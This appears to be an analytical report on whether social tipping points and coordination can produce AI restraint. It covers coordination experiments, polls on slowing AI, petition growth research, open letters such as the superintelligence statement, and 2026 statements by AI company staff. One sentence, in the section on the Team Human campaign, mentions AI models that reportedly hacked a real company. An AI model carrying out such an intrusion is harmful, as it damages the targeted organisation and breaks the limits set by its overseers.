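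In the race experiment, a setback harmed only the company that had taken the risk, whereas the main danger in the debate about AI is harm to everyone else. Players who chose Safe were protecting their own prize, so the experiment shows how people respond to a rival who cuts corners but not whether they would hold back for the sake of others.

### The 25 percent rule

The naming experiment gave rise to a popular rule that a committed quarter of any group can change the whole group. Atlas of Science ran the headline *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*. Research Live's *Tip the balance* quoted Centola as saying that companies could eliminate sexism from office culture "if only a few more people join the cause". The paper, however, states that 25 percent "is not expected to be a universal value".

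Even for naming a face, the experiment narrows the tipping point only to between 21 and 25 percent, and it used only ten groups. In a group of 20, four people make up 20 percent and five make up 25, so a group that size cannot test anything in between. The model's prediction also depends on its assumptions. Supplementary calculations by Centola and colleagues put the critical minority at about 40 percent if players remember their last 100 rounds, and below 10 percent if they like the new name twice as much as the old one.

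Estimates of the critical mass from similar studies of other groups vary widely, from 3.5 to 40 percent according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024). In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), AI language models played the naming game with one another. The committed share needed to overturn a name ranged from 2 percent with one model to 67 percent with another, partly because some models strongly preferred certain names. These figures are weak evidence about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that language models behave inconsistently in such simulations. Its own simulations suggest that the critical mass also depends on who meets whom.

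The rule is least accurate when people must give something up to change. In both the baseline blue-and-green groups and the groups with party pictures, far more than a quarter of members had reason to switch, yet the baseline groups stayed with blue and the others stayed divided. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of members who contributed at the start was two and a half times the supposed critical mass, but contributions still collapsed.

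The rule also fails to distinguish sympathisers from committed people. Centola's scripted players never gave way, however much a real person would have suffered for holding out. If a quarter of AI researchers privately favour a pause but would stop saying so under pressure from an employer, they are not committed in the way those players were. A campaign can cite the experiment as evidence that a determined minority may be enough to change what a profession considers normal, but it has no good reason to aim for 25 percent, especially if it hopes to change what companies do.

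### Students and developers

The players in these experiments faced some of the same problems as AI developers. Those who moved first gave up the most, everyone watched what the others had just done, and expectations often decided the result. The five-player groups in Magdeburg also had about as many members as there are leading American AI companies.

The stakes were far smaller. Andreoni's students earned an average of $36.10 for a session of up to 75 minutes, and a token in Magdeburg was worth ten euro cents. Larger stakes might make party labels matter less, because people would lose more by refusing to switch, but they would also make it more tempting to keep running while others stopped.

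Secrecy would make cooperation among AI developers harder than it was in the laboratory. In Magdeburg, every player's contribution became public after each round, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still broke down. The racers could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. A developer cannot be certain of any of these things about its rivals, and may act on a rumour of a secret training run.

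The players also had equal power, since each had one vote and the same choices. One person is 5 percent of a group of 20, but one of six frontier developers is almost 17 percent, and the leading developer's decision may matter more than all the others'. Andreoni's smaller groups tipped more often than the baseline groups, but they took longer to change, and their members earned less than those in any other condition. One reluctant company could make a transition in the AI industry similarly slow.

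Governments are more like the Magdeburg players than companies are, because they can agree on the rules in advance. Barrett and Dannenberg compare their results with the history of oil pollution at sea. Negotiators spent more than 50 years trying to limit the oil that tankers discharged, which was cheap in theory but hard to monitor. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to keep oil and ballast water apart. Ports could turn away ships that did not comply, so each shipowner had reason to adopt the standard once enough ports enforced it. Governments would have the same kind of leverage if they bought AI only from members of a restraint agreement.

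Such leverage does not always work. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports a later experiment that linked cooperation on trade to cooperation on a shared benefit. Whether the link helped or hurt depended on how much the players stood to gain from trade compared with the shared benefit. A government that made access to its market conditional on AI restraint would therefore also put some of its trade at risk.

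## Surveys of private support and of what people think others believe

The students in Andreoni's experiment already had a good idea of how many people in their group wanted to switch colours, yet a poll that everyone saw still helped most groups switch. Engineers and voters know much less about one another. Before any of them acts, a survey can measure how many privately favour AI restraint and, with one more question, how many others they think agree. If many people favour restraint but few realise how many others do, publicising the results could lead many more to support it openly.

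### Polls of the American public

Several pollsters that do not campaign on AI have asked Americans whether it is moving too fast. In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 63 percent answered "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", while 16 percent were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) got 71 percent for "too fast" on a similar question in May. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, and 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27 percent answered "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

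Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose every proposal for slowing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarized a September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, asks about restraint more directly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults that the firm ran for FLI from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. They also rated reasons for building it and reasons against, such as human extinction.

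Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 percent said it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. FLI publicised the combined figure of 64 percent. In a separate question, 64 percent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI.

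The Future of Life Institute (FLI) overstated one of the other results in its campaign. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (FLI, 2025) reported that only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95 percent includes about 11 percent who wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes, and others who had no clear view.

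The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Eighty percent preferred a statement in which humans stay in charge, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for harms, while 10 percent preferred one in which AI moves fast under few rules. The first statement combines several promises, so the result doesn't show how many people chose it because they wanted slower AI. A narrower, more useful question asked whether to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support; 69 percent agreed and 9 percent disagreed.

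Surveys by other sponsors find similar support, so FLI's interest in the answer does not seem to have inflated its totals much. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 percent of 1,509 adults favoured a "temporary pause" on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until regulation is stronger, while 16 percent were opposed and 17 percent were not sure. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed roughly 1,300 likely voters on a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported the bill.

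### The alternative on offer

Support for a ban depends heavily on what the pollster offers instead. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online volunteer panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its ban would cover systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results:

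| Question | For restraint | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The last two rows describe the same ban, but support for it is two-thirds lower when safety standards are also an option. Most of these voters apparently wanted protection from dangerous AI and would accept a ban if nothing else provided it. The question format probably also raised the figure in the first row, because some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement.

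Mentioning China also changes answers. In a survey by America's New Majority Project, 19 percent at first wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. That rose to 33 percent after respondents considered China becoming the world leader, though half still preferred limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters chose stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. Gallup also found a preference for safety rules over speed, but 79 percent of its respondents thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead, so a poll that mentions only one will overstate how firmly they support it.

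Voters also disagree about whether the US should coordinate with other countries or act independently. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. A promise to slow down if China does would therefore reassure some voters and put others off.

Survey respondents may not all have the same technology in mind when asked about AI. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. The polls asked different questions, and the article attributes part of the gap to what respondents take "AI" to mean.

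### Researchers and company staff

The opinions of people who build AI bear more directly on restraint than public opinion does. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current rate and 38 percent a faster one. These researchers were far less supportive of slowing down than the public is, but they answered before the break-in at Hugging Face and before any chief executive had called for pacing.

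In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who said they worked in AI or machine learning were the group most open to unrestricted development, with 52 percent supporting it. But slow, heavily regulated development had the most support among them, so at least some must have backed both. This subgroup of a general sample is small, and its members may never have worked on a frontier model.

No one appears to have published an anonymous poll of frontier company staff on slowing down AI development, so outsiders can only guess at staff views from signatures. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the consensus among the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was striking. But the signers were self-selected, and colleagues who disagreed left no record. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Fortune that "they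 don't want a pause". If he is right, counting the 1,171 signatures as support for a pause would greatly overstate that support.

The 2023 pause letter also attracted signers who did not expect a pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, contacted its first hundred signers that spring and described their motives in *Why They're Worried*. Relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many did not believe a six-month pause would happen or achieve much, and a good number worried mainly about the pace of competition between Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Signing was a way to draw attention to these worries.

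This is better evidence of motive than the survey of Leipzig residents that Lohmann distrusted, because the signers spoke within weeks of signing, before anyone knew what the letter would achieve. But it covers only those who replied. It also suggests that a person's threshold for signing is a poor guide to their threshold for supporting a pause, since someone can sign to start an argument.

### Guessing what others think

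Climate research offers the best model for measuring misperceived support. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked each person whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many out of 100 other people in the same country would say yes. Worldwide, 69 percent were willing to give, but the average guess was 43 percent. People underestimated their fellow citizens' willingness in every country, and those who thought more of their fellow citizens would give were more willing to give too.

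Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. It can keep a group silent even without a penalty for speaking, though it matters most when there is a penalty. In Kuran's model of preference falsification, someone with a threshold of one half stays quiet if they expect 43 percent of others to speak, but speaks if they expect 69 percent. This calculation assumes that everyone who agrees will say so, which is uncertain, so correcting a misperception may have less effect than this example implies.

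Sceptics can explain part of such a gap in two other ways. People who don't know what others think tend to guess near the middle, so any view that most people hold will look underestimated. People may also exaggerate their own generosity to an interviewer while judging their neighbours realistically, in which case the guess of 43 percent could be closer to the share who would actually pay.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied this design to AI restraint. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) suggests that a language model might give a first estimate, but nobody could check it without survey answers from people about AI.

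The closest existing evidence is about what people expect to happen. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64 percent wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, but 67 percent thought it would be developed and only 23 percent thought something would prevent it. People could be pessimistic because they believe few others care, but they could equally believe that companies will ignore public concern. Publishing a poll would help much only in the first case.

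A survey on AI could also test the first objection. Researchers could ask people to guess how others answered the AI Policy Institute's two questions about a ban, where the true figures were 63 and 21 percent. If the average guess was about 45 for both, the guesses would mostly reflect uncertainty. If people guessed 40 for the first and 20 for the second, they would be tracking opinion fairly well and underestimating support only where it was high.

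### Showing people a letter

A few weeks after the 2023 pause letter, YouGov tested whether hearing about it changed people's minds. It split respondents into three groups and asked each whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent among those who got only the question, 61 percent among those who first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and 60 percent among those who also read the opposing case. Each group would have needed about 2,000 people for a three-point difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The letter may have persuaded a few people, but most of the support was there without it.

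YouGov's respondents answered in private and may already have heard about the letter in the news, so the poll does not show how a list of colleagues' names would affect an engineer deciding whether to sign. Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed", but there was no second version for comparison, so the effect of those words on its 67 percent result is unknown.

The events of 2026 provide a rougher test. OpenAI paused some of its training and Amodei called for pacing between Pew's survey in February and AP-NORC's in late September. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast was 63 percent in the first survey and 64 percent in the second. However, Pew recorded 16 percent as unsure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everyone. If unsure respondents are excluded from both surveys, the share falls from 75 to about 65 percent. There was therefore no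 visible rise in public concern after these endorsements from industry leaders, although the difference in format makes even the direction of change uncertain.

Endorsements may still have affected the parties differently. In YouGov's poll at the turn of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought so. Donald Trump had spoken against a slowdown by then, and the experiment with pictures of Trump and Biden suggests that this could matter. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already shows a 22-point gap in June and July on a different question, when 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties may have been that far apart all along on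 some questions.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer, which makes its survey better at detecting change. Over those four months, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 65 to 68 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. This suggests that opinions on AI can move quickly, at least about things that might be built nearby.

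### A survey that could measure thresholds

Answering a poll carries no risk, and none of the surveys described here measured how many others would have to act before a respondent would. Without that number, private support does not predict how many people will act. A poll might find the same share of staff in favour of a slowdown at two companies, yet all of those supporters could sign an open letter at one company while signing stalls early at the other, because everyone who hasn't signed is waiting for more signatures than the letter has.

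A better survey would name a specific act, such as signing a particular text with one's name and employer listed. An independent body would send every employee a list of possible totals, from no other signers to half the company, and ask at which totals they would sign. Lazzaro and colleagues measured thresholds for gambling this way. The survey would also ask how many colleagues each employee expects to sign, perhaps with a small payment for accurate guesses, to reveal any misperception.

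To give employees a reason to answer honestly, the body could treat their answers as conditional commitments. It would publish the largest group of names in which everyone's minimum is met, and destroy the rest. An employee who says "30 others" would then risk appearing on a list of only 31 names. Before collecting answers, the body could also show randomly chosen employees the result of an anonymous opinion poll of the company, and see whether they set lower minimums than the others.

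People with strong views would be more likely to reply, and some would not trust any promise to destroy the record of their names. The survey would also measure willingness to endorse restraint, not to practise it. Researchers could give chief executives the same kind of list, asking how many rivals would have to stop verifiably before they would halt a training run of their own. Those answers would be harder to trust, since a company could name a condition it expects its rivals never to meet.

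## Open letters and petitions to the public

A signature does not show how many other people had to sign before the signer was willing to. But petition websites record how support grows, sometimes hour by hour, and researchers have used these records to follow tens of thousands of petitions. The data include the many forgotten petitions, so they are a good baseline for judging the few famous open letters on AI.

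### How petitions grow

*Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2013) tracked all 19,789 petitions on the UK government's website between August 2011 and February 2013. Anyone in the country could start a petition, and the site showed a running total of signatures. The government promised an official response to petitions that reached 10,000 signatures, and those that reached 100,000 qualified for a parliamentary debate. Half of the petitions never got a second signature. About 4 percent reached 1,000, 0.7 percent reached 10,000 and 0.1 percent, or roughly 20 petitions, reached 100,000.

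Successful petitions grew almost immediately. Those that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours, and what happened after the first 24 hours made little difference to a petition's outcome. The pattern was similar on an earlier government site, which required only 500 signatures for a response. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates*, found that 534 of the site's 8,326 petitions reached 500 signatures. Of these, 230 did so on the day they opened and only five took more than four months.

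Yasseri and colleagues describe this with a growth rate that fades. If N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, then

N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ r(t))

Here μ is the appeal of a particular petition and r(t) is the outreach factor, which is the same for every petition on the site and shrinks with time. Suppose a petition starts with 100 signatures and grows by 50 percent in the first hour and 25 percent in the second, with the growth rate halving each hour after that. It levels off at about 240 signatures. If it kept growing by 50 percent an hour, it would have nearly 5,800 after ten hours. On the real site, the outreach factor fell to 0.1 percent within ten hours.

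A threshold model with bunched thresholds predicts that a successful petition will grow slowly at first, speed up as it passes its tipping point and then level off, in an S-shaped curve. Yasseri and colleagues found no slow start, even in hourly data. They suggest that signing is so easy, especially when the site hides signers' names, that many people will sign whatever the total. The organiser would then mainly need to reach those people before attention moves on. About half of the site's visitors came from Facebook or Twitter, where a post soon drops out of sight.

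Granovetter said his model would in effect be falsified if most people's thresholds were 0 or 100 percent, and these petitions come close to that case. But a charity that emails its members before posting a petition may build critical mass that the website cannot record. The study of the earlier site took the opposite view and treated sudden jumps in daily signatures as signs of tipping points, but one email to a large mailing list could produce the same jumps.

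Official signature targets also affect how petitions grow. Between 2015 and 2017, 486 of the 10,950 petitions that the government accepted reached 10,000 signatures and 65 reached 100,000, according to *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019). Signing slowed after each target, perhaps because organisers stopped campaigning or because people thought the petition had already succeeded. An extra signature matters most when a petition is just short of its target and much less after it has passed. Some petitions keep growing anyway, such as the one for a second referendum on leaving the European Union, which 4.15 million people signed.

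### Whether people respond to the total

People may sign a popular petition because it is popular, or because whatever attracted the earlier signers attracts them too. To separate these explanations, Margetts, John and colleagues asked 668 people whether they would sign six petitions on international issues such as cluster bombs and climate change (*Social information and political participation on the internet*, 2011). Some saw no signature totals. The others saw totals from real petitions, which were below 100, between 100 and 1 million, or above 1 million.

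Participants who saw no signature total agreed to sign 61.5 percent of the petitions. The share was 0.9 points lower with a small total and 1.9 points higher with a medium one, and chance could easily explain either difference. With a total above a million, the share was 66.7 percent, and chance would produce a rise that large less than 2 percent of the time. A total in the tens of thousands, which is typical of a successful open letter on AI, may therefore add almost no signatures by itself.

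In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) tested whether early signatures attract more. They posted 400 petitions on Change.org, all calling for higher taxes to reduce inequality, and arranged for 5, 23, 41 or 59 supporters to sign each one at the start. One stranger signed 321 of the 400. Excluding such repeat signers, petitions that started with 5 signatures attracted an average of 0.47 strangers, and those that started with 59 attracted 0.81. It therefore took about 150 extra starting signatures to attract one more stranger, whereas a self-sustaining cascade needs each signature to bring in about one more. Van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that the effect was too small to make much difference even to popular petitions.

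That conclusion is debatable because hardly anyone saw these petitions and could respond to the total. Adding 54 starting signatures raised support by about 70 percent, which would matter a lot on a page with a million visitors. But that increase was only one signer for every three petitions, and it shrinks to 9 percent if repeat signers count. The experiment also excluded two other ways a large total can help, because its petitions were too small to appear on the site's list of popular petitions and their starting signers did not forward them to friends.

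In March 2012 the UK government's petition site began listing on its homepage the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2014) found no significant change in the total number of signatures per day, but the most popular petitions received more of them and the others fewer. The list apparently influenced which petitions people signed when they had already come looking for something to sign. If the same happens with AI, publicity about how quickly one letter is gaining signatures may mostly draw people away from other letters.

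Asking people directly seems to work better than showing them how many others have signed. Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016) found private messages on Twitter highly effective at winning signatures. They also encouraged randomly chosen signers to tweet the petition to their followers, and found evidence that this spread support in only one of two experiments. In *Leadership without Leaders?*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2013) found that extraverts and people who believe they control what happens to them were more willing to go first in laboratory games about paying for a shared benefit.

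### Five letters on AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Early signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures when it made the news and eventually passed 30,000.

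The Statement on AI Risk, which followed in May, included no demand to stop any work. It opened with about 350 names, which the organisers checked by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The Center listed among the signers John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, co-founders of OpenAI, which a pause would have affected most, and Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI companies Inflection and Stability. In the invented example of a letter with 100 possible signers, a weaker text lowered everyone's threshold, and the same may have happened here. But executives also had little reason to refuse a text that left their companies free to carry on.

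In September 2025 another group of campaigners urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" that AI must never cross. More than 200 researchers and others backed the call at its launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. Its signers include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The first signers included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. This mix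 makes it harder to see the statement as one party's cause, which is useful if party symbols can stop a group from tipping, as they did in Ehret's experiment. Engadget noted that neither Musk nor the heads of OpenAI and Meta had signed.

Even signers of this short text disagreed about its meaning. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quoted Russell as saying that it only proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. In the same weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement did not explain how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a public consensus would motivate people to work out the details.

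*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, by contrast, lists 33 principles. They include the same prohibition on superintelligence, along with child protection, labels on AI-generated content and a rule against legal personhood for AI. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presented it as the work of conservative and progressive groups, faith organisations and labour unions. An organisation can sign because of one principle and care little about the others, so its signature is weak evidence that it supports AI restraint. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement on workers' rights.

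*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) had the backing of more than 40 organisations at its launch, according to Attack of the Fanboy, which cited NBC News. By mid-July, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had signed it, including Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Suleyman. The totals were the same on December 5, although the news of the break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's call for pacing had come in between. If the page is up to date, neither event added any signatories, though the declaration invites only organisations and prominent people to sign. A public version by the campaign group Ekō, *Pro Human Declaration*, aims for one million signatures.

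Several people have signed more than one of these letters. Bengio and Wozniak signed both of FLI's calls to halt development, and Suleyman signed in 2023 and again in 2026. Adding the totals would therefore count some supporters more than once.

### A cascade or a burst

The superintelligence statement is the only one of the five with enough dated totals to reconstruct its growth. Early news stories reported 800 signatures, then more than 1,000, then more than 1,300 in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*. By that evening FLI announced more than 15,000. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported over 29,000 that week, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter gave a total of over 50,000 in late October. FLI's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost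 65,000.

After that the records conflict. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015 signatures for the statement, but in late July the counter on the statement's own page showed 71,390, including 5,000 from Ekō's copy of the petition. FLI does not explain the difference. The larger total may include names that partner organisations collected, or the counter may have stopped updating.

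| Period | Signatures at the end | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day, October 22, 2025 | over 15,000 | 15,000 |
| To the end of October | almost 65,000 | about 5,500 |
| November to mid-June 2026, using FLI's list | 134,015 | about 300 |
| November to late July 2026, using the statement's own counter | 71,390 | about 25 |

If each signer had kept recruiting others, daily signatures should have risen with the total. Instead they fell steeply, whichever total is right. Like the successful British petitions, the statement grew through a burst of publicity that faded. The Associated Press, Fox, CNBC and the Guardian all covered the launch, so tens of thousands of people probably heard of the statement at about the same time and signed without waiting for others to sign, like Weber's pedestrians opening their umbrellas in the rain.

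Totals this far apart cannot rule out every kind of cascade. Signers may have recruited one another within the first few hours, or a popular video in January may have set off a second burst that the average hides. The most important cascade may have happened before the launch, while FLI gathered its first several hundred names. A former national security adviser deciding whether to appear beside Steve Bannon probably cared a good deal who else had agreed. By the end of October the number of Nobel laureates on the list had risen from five to eight, but nobody outside FLI knows how many laureates it had asked.

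Some ordinary signers seem to value signing alongside others. One reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter wrote that they were proud to be among the first 1,000 to sign and felt that most people were at last in the same boat.

### Pledges of costly action

In the experiment by Margetts and colleagues, participants could also donate 20 pence of their payment to each cause. They signed 63 percent of the petitions but donated to only 40 percent, so even a 20 pence donation was evidently enough to lose a third of the signers. Small totals discouraged donations to most of the causes, and large ones did little to encourage them.

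*March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge because, they say, small marches "can send the wrong message". This is a conditional commitment with a minimum participation clause, and it removes the risk of travelling to Washington for a march of 200 people. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the page's designer similarly argues that it is not obvious small protests achieve anything.

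By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 percent of the target, and 1,896 had signed up for notifications. Even on the lower count, the superintelligence statement had about 68 signatures for every pledge. The two campaigns reached different audiences, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how much support falls when people are asked to travel rather than sign.

Fear of marching alone cannot explain the shortfall, since the pledge guards against it. Many people may never have heard of the march. Others may not want to attend even with 100,000 other people, or may see the public total and decide that pledging is pointless. In the online discussion of the pledge, one person who had pledged despite disagreeing with the book suspected that the page's wording put off others like them. The page opens with the organisers' belief that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth,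 which might make people who oppose superintelligence for milder reasons feel unwelcome.

A march of 100,000 would attract people who would not cross the country for one of 10,000, but a lower target is easier to reach. Asking each person for their own minimum could show whether a march of 5,000 is already possible, which a single fixed target cannot do. But the pledge has no deadline, and the organisers say reaching the target may take years. A frightening event could revive it, which would be unusual for an ordinary petition.

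Team Human, which launched in the autumn of 2026, relies instead on the reach of the online creators behind it. Its one-sentence demand is "a global slowdown through international agreements", and signing requires only a name, an email address and a postcode. According to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. They include Mark Rober, with 83 million, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with nearly 26 million. If one subscriber in a thousand signed, the campaign would collect 300,000 names, more than twice the highest total for the superintelligence statement. The real audience is smaller than 300 million, because many people follow several of these channels.

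This approach suits what Yasseri and colleagues found, since it reaches millions of people who might sign at once but have never seen a letter on AI. The campaign also tries to create a bandwagon effect by telling visitors that the heads of the four leading AI companies and 68 percent of voters already want some form of slowdown. The creators' reasons vary. One cites the AI models that hacked a real company in July, another the environment, and a third misinformation. Subscribers may sign because they trust a favourite creator, which would make the list a better measure of that creator's influence than of concern about AI.

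The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and it can use the postcodes to send each American signature to the signer's own representative. A member of Congress may care more about 800 signatures from their own district than about 300,000 from around the world.

### What signature counts leave out

Signature counts leave out people who declined to sign, and FLI has not published how many people read the superintelligence statement. Records can also omit entire petitions. The White House's former petition site publicly listed only petitions that gained 150 signatures within 30 days, so the 3,682 petitions in *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017) exclude those that fell short.

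The order of names on a list also doesn't reliably show the order in which people decided to sign. Organisers approach well-known people privately and release their names together, so a list may show 800 people signing on the same morning when some had agreed weeks before and others agreed only after hearing who else had. Without the dates of those private agreements, nobody can infer thresholds from the list.

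Signature counts do not show whether signers saw the running total. Someone who watched the total climb before signing is counted the same as someone who followed a friend's link and never noticed it. A campaign could log the total displayed at each visit, including visits that end without a signature, but no AI campaign appears to have published such records.

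## Statements by AI company staff and chief executives in 2026

The organisers of a public petition rarely know how many people saw it and declined to sign. When the signers work for a handful of AI companies, outsiders can at least compare the number of signers at each company with the size of its staff. Between February and September 2026, staff and chief executives made a series of statements about limiting AI, and reporters recorded who spoke and when, in one case to the hour.

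### The February letter

In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to accept these uses, and staff at the two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse as well. The letter was about military uses of AI, not the speed of development, but the signers faced a similar coordination problem. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

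The letter was thus an attempt to create common knowledge, but it could only partly succeed. Google's executives could learn from it what some OpenAI staff thought, but they needed to know what OpenAI's executives would do.

The organisers verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous. An anonymous signature carries little risk and still adds one to the total, but a colleague who is waiting for a particular person, or for two friends, to sign cannot tell from it whether they have. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that roughly half of the signers had given their names when the total had passed 450.

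Most people signed the letter after it became public. It had just over 200 signatures on the evening of February 26 and nearly 900 by March 10, when Fortune (2026) reported on it. Most signers worked at Google, which is much larger than OpenAI. The first count included more than 160 people from Google, about 0.08 percent of the nearly 200,000 people its parent company employed, and more than 40 from OpenAI, at least 0.4 percent of its workforce of fewer than 10,000.

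Google staff may also have found it harder to recruit one another. A person who spoke to Fortune in May said the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after staff protested against Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract. If people sign only after hearing from several colleagues, as in Centola and Macy's model, closing those channels removes many of the ties a campaign needs.

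### From "pause" to "pace"

On June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Axios called the company the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism. On June 3, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

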